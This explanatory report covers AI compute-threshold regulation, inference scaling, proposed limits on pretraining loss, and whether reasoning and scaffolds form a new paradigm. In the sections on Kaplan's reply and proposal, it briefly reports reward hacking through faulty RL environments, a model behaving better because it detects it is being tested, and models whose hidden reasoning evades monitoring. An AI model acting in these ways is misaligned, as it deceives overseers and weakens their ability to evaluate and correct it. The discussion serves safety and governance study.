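Better data and algorithms also weaken the link between compute and ability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and said that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect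 Anthropic more than most other companies.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a cutoff of 10^25 could burden smaller developers and help richer ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he estimates that training leading models takes about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. McCandlish's disclosure, four days later, suggests the gap is much smaller for some of them. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, would also address part of his objection.

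A lower threshold would still go out of date. If training efficiency improves a little less than twofold a year, as Patel and Han measured in small models, then in about three and a half years a developer could do with 10^25 operations what takes 10^26 today. McCandlish thinks this progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

### Ord's analysis

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for rules and limits based on training depend on whether companies use the extra inference compute to serve customers or to train better models.

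Stealing or downloading a model's weights becomes somewhat less valuable to anyone who wants to serve customers with the model, because they must still pay for long thinking at every use. The first human-level systems would also have less impact if they cost more to run than a person costs to hire. Developers would have less need for enormous data centres, and training-compute thresholds could lose some of their force. Ord has become more cautious about the thresholds. The February version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), predicted that rapid inference scaling would "derail" governance by such thresholds, while the October version says that it could "potentially undermine" them.

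High running costs may not give society much extra time. At Epoch AI's estimated rates of decline, a system that now costs ten times as much as a professional would cost the same within about a year and a half.

Inference compute inside a laboratory could have larger effects, through a process called iterated distillation and amplification:

1. A model works on many hard problems, using very long chains of thought or many attempts.
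2. The developer keeps the best solutions.
3. The developer trains a model of about the same size to produce such solutions with much less thinking.
4. The improved model starts the next round.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved by a similar method. Ord thinks the results could range from a revival of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement. The EU's count of training compute should include the first step, since it produces synthetic data. But a regulator would need the developer's records to check the figure.

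### Testing the thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has proposed that countries agree to stop work on superintelligence until they know how to build it safely. The proposal's thresholds are much lower than those in any of these laws. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23, and require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for MIRI's fellowship, examined whether inference scaling would let developers get around such limits.

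Ruiloba Portilla combined published test results from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's figures for the models' training compute. The study used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a 2025 mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band, then did the same for models grouped by training compute, from 10^22 to 10^27 operations.

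Scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute. The two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, so the exact rate is uncertain. Both figures fall within the 10- to 100-fold range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier.

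Ord was concerned that a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^27. That is three tenfold steps, so if the gains continued that far, it would take roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens (14³ to 25³). The full jump is unlikely because the curves level off, but a single step looks feasible. Under a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, anyone who could pay 14 to 25 times as much per answer could therefore still get some of the performance of a 10^25 model.

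The exchange rate also depends on the task. The study compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were released on the same day. The larger model used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Each gain was estimated from only two settings, low and high effort, but the pattern agrees with Snell and colleagues' finding that extra thinking helps least on the hardest questions.

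Models released in every half-year showed diminishing returns from using more tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could also use more tokens before their scores levelled off. If that continues, models under the same training threshold will become more and more capable.

The study found that the conditions for iterated distillation are in place, but it could not observe whether laboratories are doing it. Developers increasingly train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal rule suggests, which makes it cheap to generate training data. The cost of running Artificial Analysis' main index at a given score fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging gave rates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold.

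Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful, but that regulators should allow for gains from inference when setting them and keep tracking the exchange rate. The evidence for this is limited. Models with more training compute are often also newer, so part of their advantage may come from better algorithms. The training figures for most closed models are outside estimates, and McCandlish says people have tended to overestimate Anthropic's. The study also leaves out methods that make repeated attempts and select the right one.

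### A limit on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss falls whether the improvement comes from compute, data or algorithms, so a limit based on loss avoids one weakness of a compute threshold. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, he proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and agree not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

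Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and OpenAI's unreleased model is at 0.732. At the rate METR estimated for 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Companies would first have to agree on how to measure the loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard and that OpenAI had not yet made a specific proposal. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

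Cheating is a bigger problem. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. More subtly, a developer could multiply every probability by 0.95 and give the remaining 5% to a dummy token that never occurs in the text. This would raise the measured loss by −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, about a third of OpenAI's recent yearly improvement, and the developer could remove the dummy token afterwards. Auditors with access to the training code would catch this trick, but Larsen and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what counts as cheating if a company changes its training objective for other reasons.

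### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan agrees that AI systems must not improve themselves without human oversight. He sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses gains from RL. A loss limit that permitted o3 could have stopped GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score.

His second objection, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), is that developers have little reason to keep pretraining loss an accurate measure. They could change the learning rate at the end of training or add other objectives, which would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

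Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards RL. They could apply very heavy RL to small base models, or move next-token training into the RL stage. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in the rewards of one environment can teach a model to pursue a high score in unintended ways. Anthropic links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

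Anthropic also compared four models that had gone through the same later training, and those with stronger base models showed less misaligned behaviour on an automated audit. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better during the audit than it otherwise would have.

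Models with lower loss also pose a risk. OpenAI found that they can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the monitoring models can improve too, and he considers unrestricted RL the greater danger. Scores for four models from one company are not enough to settle which danger is greater.

A limit would also give laboratories time to find better training methods, as Lorica notes in a summary of Kaplan's post. Larsen and colleagues describe the resulting overhang, in which unused research accumulates and a company that later breaks or leaves the agreement can apply all of it at once. They also think it plausible that today's base models are good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a limit on loss, preferably with restrictions on research into pretraining algorithms, because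 a delay has value even if companies later catch up.

Ivanov found that about half of open-weight models' progress did not depend on lower loss. From this he infers that a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave the same way. Companies under a limit would probably move more staff and computing power into RL, which could make the slowdown smaller.

### Kaplan's proposal

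Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and track three other things alongside it:

- the general capability of the finished model, on a scale such as the ECI;
- its ability to evade monitoring, which developers would measure with dedicated internal tests;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research still involves humans.

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees', which Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to allow. They could test models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. Kaplan also supports an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI capabilities research. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

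This plan covers RL, which a limit on loss does not. But unlike loss, the benchmark scores it depends on change with the scaffold and token budget testers use. Anthropic's comparison already has this problem because, according to 机器之心, the company tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

### What a safety test must specify

A limit on a finished model's ability has to specify the scaffold used in testing. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort testers put into scaffolds, tools and prompts to get the best out of a model. Tests for a safety limit should use the strongest scaffold available, because a model that seems safe in a simple loop may be unsafe with a better scaffold. If the concern is a company's internal use of its model, the tests should use the scaffold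 its own researchers use.

The test also has to state the token budget. Suppose a rule forbade the release of any model that could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. AISI estimates that the best models can manage tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so the rule would allow their release if they were tested at the smaller budget and forbid it at the larger one. Regulators could base the budget on what a plausible attacker would pay and allow for falling prices.

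The number of attempts matters most for rare successes. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, a test of five attempts will find no success about 90% of the time. An attacker who makes fifty attempts has a 64% chance of getting in at least once, and needs no separate verifier because a successful break-in is obvious. Safety evaluators should report how many attempts they allowed and whether one success was enough to count. They should also repeat the test when a better scaffold appears, even if nobody has retrained the model.

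## Is this amplification of the model or a new paradigm?

People who accept the same measurements of reasoning models and scaffolds still disagree about whether the gains amount to a new paradigm. They disagree partly about how AI systems behave and partly about what "paradigm" means, and few of them define the term.

### Two claims in one formula

Amplification is a gain that depends on the underlying model and cannot grow far while that model stays fixed. If longer thinking and scaffolds only amplify, a developer who keeps adding to them soon gets little for the money and has to train a better model to go further. A new paradigm is a new source of progress that keeps producing gains as developers scale it up, even when the underlying model stays fixed. In that case, a developer could stop pretraining today and still get steady gains by spending more on longer thinking and scaffolds.

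Both claims fit one formula:

E = C × m(C, s)

C is the compute that went into the underlying model, and s is the amount of the addition, such as how many times longer than normal the model thinks. The multiplier m is the compute-equivalent gain. E is effective compute, the training compute a model without the addition would need to get the same score. m depends on s and may also depend on C, because a better model may gain more or less from the same addition.

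The claims differ on how m changes when s grows and C stays fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thinking ten times longer gives a multiplier of 4. If longer thinking only amplifies the model, the multiplier might reach 6 at a hundred times the normal length and 6.5 at a thousand times, and never pass 7. If it is a new paradigm, the multiplier might reach 16 and then 64 at those lengths, growing fourfold with each tenfold increase. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so steady fourfold growth adds about the same number of points at each step. Demanding more than that would be unfair, since pretraining also needs exponentially growing compute for steady gains.

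For longer thinking and scaffolds, "the model stays fixed" means the weights don't change. RL changes the weights, so the fixed part has to be the pretrained base.

### Three tests

**Scaling.** A researcher keeps the model fixed and increases the addition tenfold, several times in a row. One step is not enough, because the two invented curves are identical up to a multiplier of 4. The tasks also have to be hard enough, since any curve flattens once the system solves nearly everything. Scaffolds are awkward to test this way, because a developer can let a model write ten times as many tokens but can't scale a test suite in the same way. The developer can, however, scale the number of agents or the computing used to search automatically for better scaffolds.

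To test **carry-over**, the researcher then applies the same addition to the next, larger model. Suppose the addition multiplies effective compute by 5 on a model trained with 10^25 operations, and the next model is trained with 10^26. If the multiplier stays at 5, effective compute grows tenfold, from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26. If the multiplier falls to 2 because the new model has learned to do some of what the addition did, effective compute grows only fourfold. If the multiplier rises to 20 because the new model uses the addition more skilfully, effective compute grows fortyfold. The comparison has to use multipliers, or a similar measure, to avoid a ceiling effect.

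Whether a weak model with a good system can affordably replace a stronger one depends on how many queries it serves and how much each answer is worth. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that using 14 to 25 times as many tokens can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose a small model costs $10 million to train and one cent per query. A model with ten times the training compute would cost $100 million to train and 3.2 cents per query, because it has about 3.2 times as many parameters. The small model could match it by thinking longer, at 14 to 25 cents per query, and would be cheaper overall up to roughly 410 to 830 million queries. Replacing a thousandfold increase would cost about $30 to $160 per query, if the gains continued that far. That may be bearable for a research problem but not for fixing the shop's discount rule.

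| Test | If the additions only amplify | If they are a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling: same model, more of the addition | The multiplier levels off, at a height that depends on the model | The multiplier keeps growing by a similar factor at each tenfold increase |
| Carry-over: same addition, larger model | The gain lasts, and may grow because the model is better | The gain lasts, and keeps growing with scale on the new model too |
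| Substitution: weak model with the addition against a strong model that also has it | The weak model catches up only across a small gap in training compute | The weak model can catch up across a large gap, and the cost stays bearable |

An addition that stops helping with the next model only made up for a temporary weakness, so it is neither amplification nor a new paradigm. The carry-over test can show whether a gain lasts, but it often can't distinguish amplification from a new paradigm, because a multiplier that stays the same across models is consistent with both.

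### Pretraining as the source

Pachocki holds the amplification view because he thinks the techniques developers add to pretraining mostly harness the intelligence it produces. In terms of the formula, C is the source, and m determines how much of it users can access.

The hardest fact to reconcile with this view is that o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although their pretraining losses were almost the same. Pachocki can reply that this shows a large multiplier, not an unlimited one, because a single improvement on one base model doesn't show where the gains level off. His claim also includes the word "mostly", which allows for some exceptions.

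Another weakness is that the loss doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Raschka, however, finds it fascinating how well the loss still tracks how good models seem in real use. Both can be right, because a measure can be reliable for ranking finished models but not for predicting what the next one will do. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms for training AI could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

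### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised a more optimistic version of the amplification view in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares early language models to a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Chain-of-thought prompting removed this handicap by letting models write out their steps. He calls such changes "unhobbling", meaning that they release ability a model already has, often with only a fraction of the compute used in pretraining.

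His examples cover RL from human ratings, chain of thought, scaffolds, tools and longer context windows. In one, human raters liked the answers of a small model trained on their feedback as much as those of a model more than 100 times larger without that training. In another, METR tested systems built on the same GPT-4 base on agent tasks. The base model alone scored 5%, the released version scored 20%, and later versions with better post-training, tools and scaffolds scored nearly 40%. Because C stayed fixed, the whole rise came from m.

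Aschenbrenner also predicted a large gain from longer thinking. He estimated that models in 2024 could usefully think for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Reaching millions of tokens, equivalent to months, would take four more tenfold increases. He converted these into training gains using Andy Jones's 2021 experiments with the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 tenfold increases in computing during play matched one tenfold increase in training. At that rate, four increases would be worth about three in pretraining, or very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The Hex rate has held up fairly well for language models, for which Ruiloba Portilla's figures give 1.15 to 1.4. But those figures cover a single tenfold step in training, and Aschenbrenner's forecast requires the rate to hold over three.

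The idea of latent ability can explain any result after the fact. If an addition helps, one can say the ability was hidden in the model, and if it doesn't, that the ability wasn't there. Aschenbrenner admits that unhobbling is the hardest kind of progress to quantify, and his forecast lists it separately from increases in effective compute. One of his comparisons also does not meet the substitution test. GPT-3.5 with a scaffold beat GPT-4 on short programming problems, but GPT-4 had no scaffold in that comparison, and its users could have added one.

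He did not rule out the rival claim either. He thought an AI that could do a remote worker's job would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, though perhaps not a much better one. He also wrote that the release of long thinking "could be a paradigm-shift" that speeds up progress further.

### One budget for training and running

Sam Altman writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the combined resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He adds that it appears possible to spend arbitrary amounts of money and get "continuous and predictable gains".

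He doesn't specify how the resources combine, and the answer matters. A long answer from a model the size of Chinchilla takes about 10^15 operations, a ten-billionth of a training run of 10^25. If the formula added the two amounts before taking the logarithm, thinking time would make no visible difference. The natural alternative is to add the logarithms:

I = a·ln T + b·ln R

Here I is intelligence, T is training compute, R is the compute used for an answer, and a and b are positive constants. Data is left out for simplicity. Each tenfold increase in R adds the same amount, b·ln 10, to the intelligence of any model. This equation expresses the claim that inference-time scaling is a new paradigm, because the multiplier, R^(b/a), never levels off as R grows.

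Measured curves don't all behave like this. In AISI's tests of larger token budgets, the older models stopped improving early on research mathematics, and every model stopped early on medical conversations. If b shrinks to zero at a point that depends on the model and the task, a user can't spend arbitrary amounts and keep gaining. Altman's formula may still fairly summarise a period when developers increased every resource at once, because growth in T would have hidden a levelling-off in R.

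In his other two observations, Altman estimated that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and argued that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence grows so fast that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If he's right about the value, even a very expensive gain can be worth buying. But the value of future gains is much harder to measure than their cost, and Altman runs a company that depends on such investment.

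### RL as a second paradigm

In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the American policy research organisation RAND called RL for reasoning "an additional paradigm". It said that scaling from 2012 to 2023 meant training larger models on more data. In 2024 developers added RL that trains models to write chains of thought, and performance then also improved with more compute during use. RAND judged that RL was still at an early stage and might keep advancing alongside pretraining.

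There is some evidence that the curve has the right shape. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, to produce "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps, meaning that going from 100 to 1,000 training steps raises the score by as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pretrained base stays the same throughout, so this is the result a new paradigm should give on the scaling test, at least over that range. Microsoft AI also developed the model from scratch and rejected distillation from stronger models as a way to acquire capabilities, so the climb is less likely to reflect copied ability.

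The main objection, from Ord, is that RL stops being cheap once its budget matches that of pretraining. Performance can keep improving with more RL, but further gains can become too expensive to pursue. Epoch AI replied that better RL methods might yield more improvement from each increase in compute.

### Sutskever's age of research

In 2024 Sutskever predicted that pretraining would end. In November 2025 he went further, telling Patel in the podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* that AI had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers.

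He said the age of scaling was different because it had a reliable recipe. Companies knew that putting more compute and data into a larger network would produce a better model, so the investment was low-risk. But data is finite, and he didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, though it would certainly make a difference. He listed three ways forward: a different recipe for pretraining, RL, or something else.

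Sutskever agreed that companies had moved from scaling pretraining to scaling RL, and he had heard that they now spent more compute on RL. But he "wouldn't even call it scaling". A long attempt at a task uses a lot of compute and teaches the model relatively little, so he thinks developers should ask whether they could use the compute more productively. One remedy he favours is a value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going. If it indicates after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, the model can learn from the failure at once instead of waiting for the final score.

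His deeper complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks today's models resemble the first. RL teams choose what to train on, and he suspects they take inspiration from the benchmarks their companies want to do well on. If he's right, RL's multiplier is large on tasks like those in training and much smaller elsewhere, and benchmark scores exaggerate how far RL has replaced pretraining.

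Within three months of the interview, OpenAI's pretraining loss began the steep fall that Cotra and Denain measured, which tested the first half of Sutskever's claim. If gw is right that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, its earlier flat loss curve was poor evidence that the recipe was exhausted. But Sutskever's full position is easier to defend than his slogan, because he had mentioned reports that Google was getting more out of pretraining and accepted that much more compute helps a company build the very best system. If the fall in 2026 came mainly from better data and algorithms, it would also fit his view that research now matters more than size.

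### The scaffold over the model

Zhang and colleagues use control theory to explain why the scaffold can matter more than the model on long tasks. They treat the model as a policy, which chooses an action based on the text it receives, and the scaffold as the controller, which determines what the model receives and how it gets feedback on mistakes. One of their measures, control lag, is the number of steps between when a failure is detected and when the correction reaches the model. If the shop's tests fail at step 6 and the scaffold passes on the result at step 16, the agent builds on faulty code for ten steps. A better model would cause fewer failures but couldn't shorten the lag, which depends on the scaffold.

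This argument supports a multiplier that lasts from one model to the next, but not a new source of progress. Lag can't fall below zero, so a scaffold that already reports every failure immediately can't improve further by reducing lag.

The scaffold can matter more than the model to a buyer choosing among current systems, even if every scaffold gain is pure amplification. Zhang and colleagues point to public results on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same scaffold, while one model's score differed by 9.5 points between two scaffolds. If, for example, the leading models differ by a factor of 2 in C and the available scaffolds by a factor of 5 in m, the choice of scaffold matters more. When the next generation arrives with ten times the effective training compute, the model becomes the bigger factor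 again. Zhang and colleagues also write that better models still matter, so their claim conflicts with Pachocki's view much less than it seems to.

### Disagreements about facts

Sutskever and Pachocki disagree about what much more pretraining would achieve. OpenAI's loss was about 0.90 when Sutskever gave his interview. If the loss follows the 2020 scaling laws, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a hundred times more compute would lower it to about 0.71, close to the 0.68 to 0.70 range in which Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. If 0.4 of the loss were irreducible, the same increase would lower it only to about 0.80, and OpenAI's loss is already below that.

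They may also disagree about what RL does. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, describe two lines of research that seem to contradict each other. In one, RL improves reasoning by teaching models to write and use longer chains of thought. In the other, RL only sharpens the base model, making it more likely to produce reasoning it was already capable of. Evidence for sharpening comes from experiments in which models improved despite being trained with noisy or incorrect rewards. Models can't learn a correct method from incorrect rewards, so in those cases the method must have come from the base model.

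Giving the base model many attempts can help show whether RL amplified an existing ability or taught a new one. Suppose RL raises a model's success on a problem from 1% to 60%. If RL only sharpened the model, the base should find the same solution about once in a hundred attempts, whereas if RL taught a new strategy, the base should never find it. The distinction is less clear when the base has a one-in-a-billion chance. It can find the solution in principle, but not in any practical number of attempts, so RL that makes the solution common has done something that more attempts could not.

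### Disagreements about the word

Caputo uses "paradigm shift" to mean that companies turn to reasoning instead of pretraining, while RAND describes a new paradigm that joins the old one. OpenAI's rapidly falling loss in 2026 is strong evidence against a shift in Caputo's sense, but not against RAND's claim. RAND's claim is also compatible with Pachocki's, since developers can scale RL as a separate activity whose results still depend on the base model.

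Altman and Sutskever similarly use "scaling" to mean different things. Altman applies it to any spending that brings predictable gains, while Sutskever reserves it for a recipe that reliably turns more resources into a better model. Sutskever also describes companies as "within the same paradigm" when they all follow the same recipe, in which case compute becomes a large part of the difference between them. In that sense a paradigm is a shared method, and it can be new even if its gains soon run out.

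The answer still depends on what "model" means. If it means the pretrained base, OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 with almost the same model, and the 22-point gain is among the best evidence for a new source of progress. If it means the finished weights, OpenAI trained a better model, and only the part of the gain that came from o3's longer thinking on each question counts as an addition to the model.
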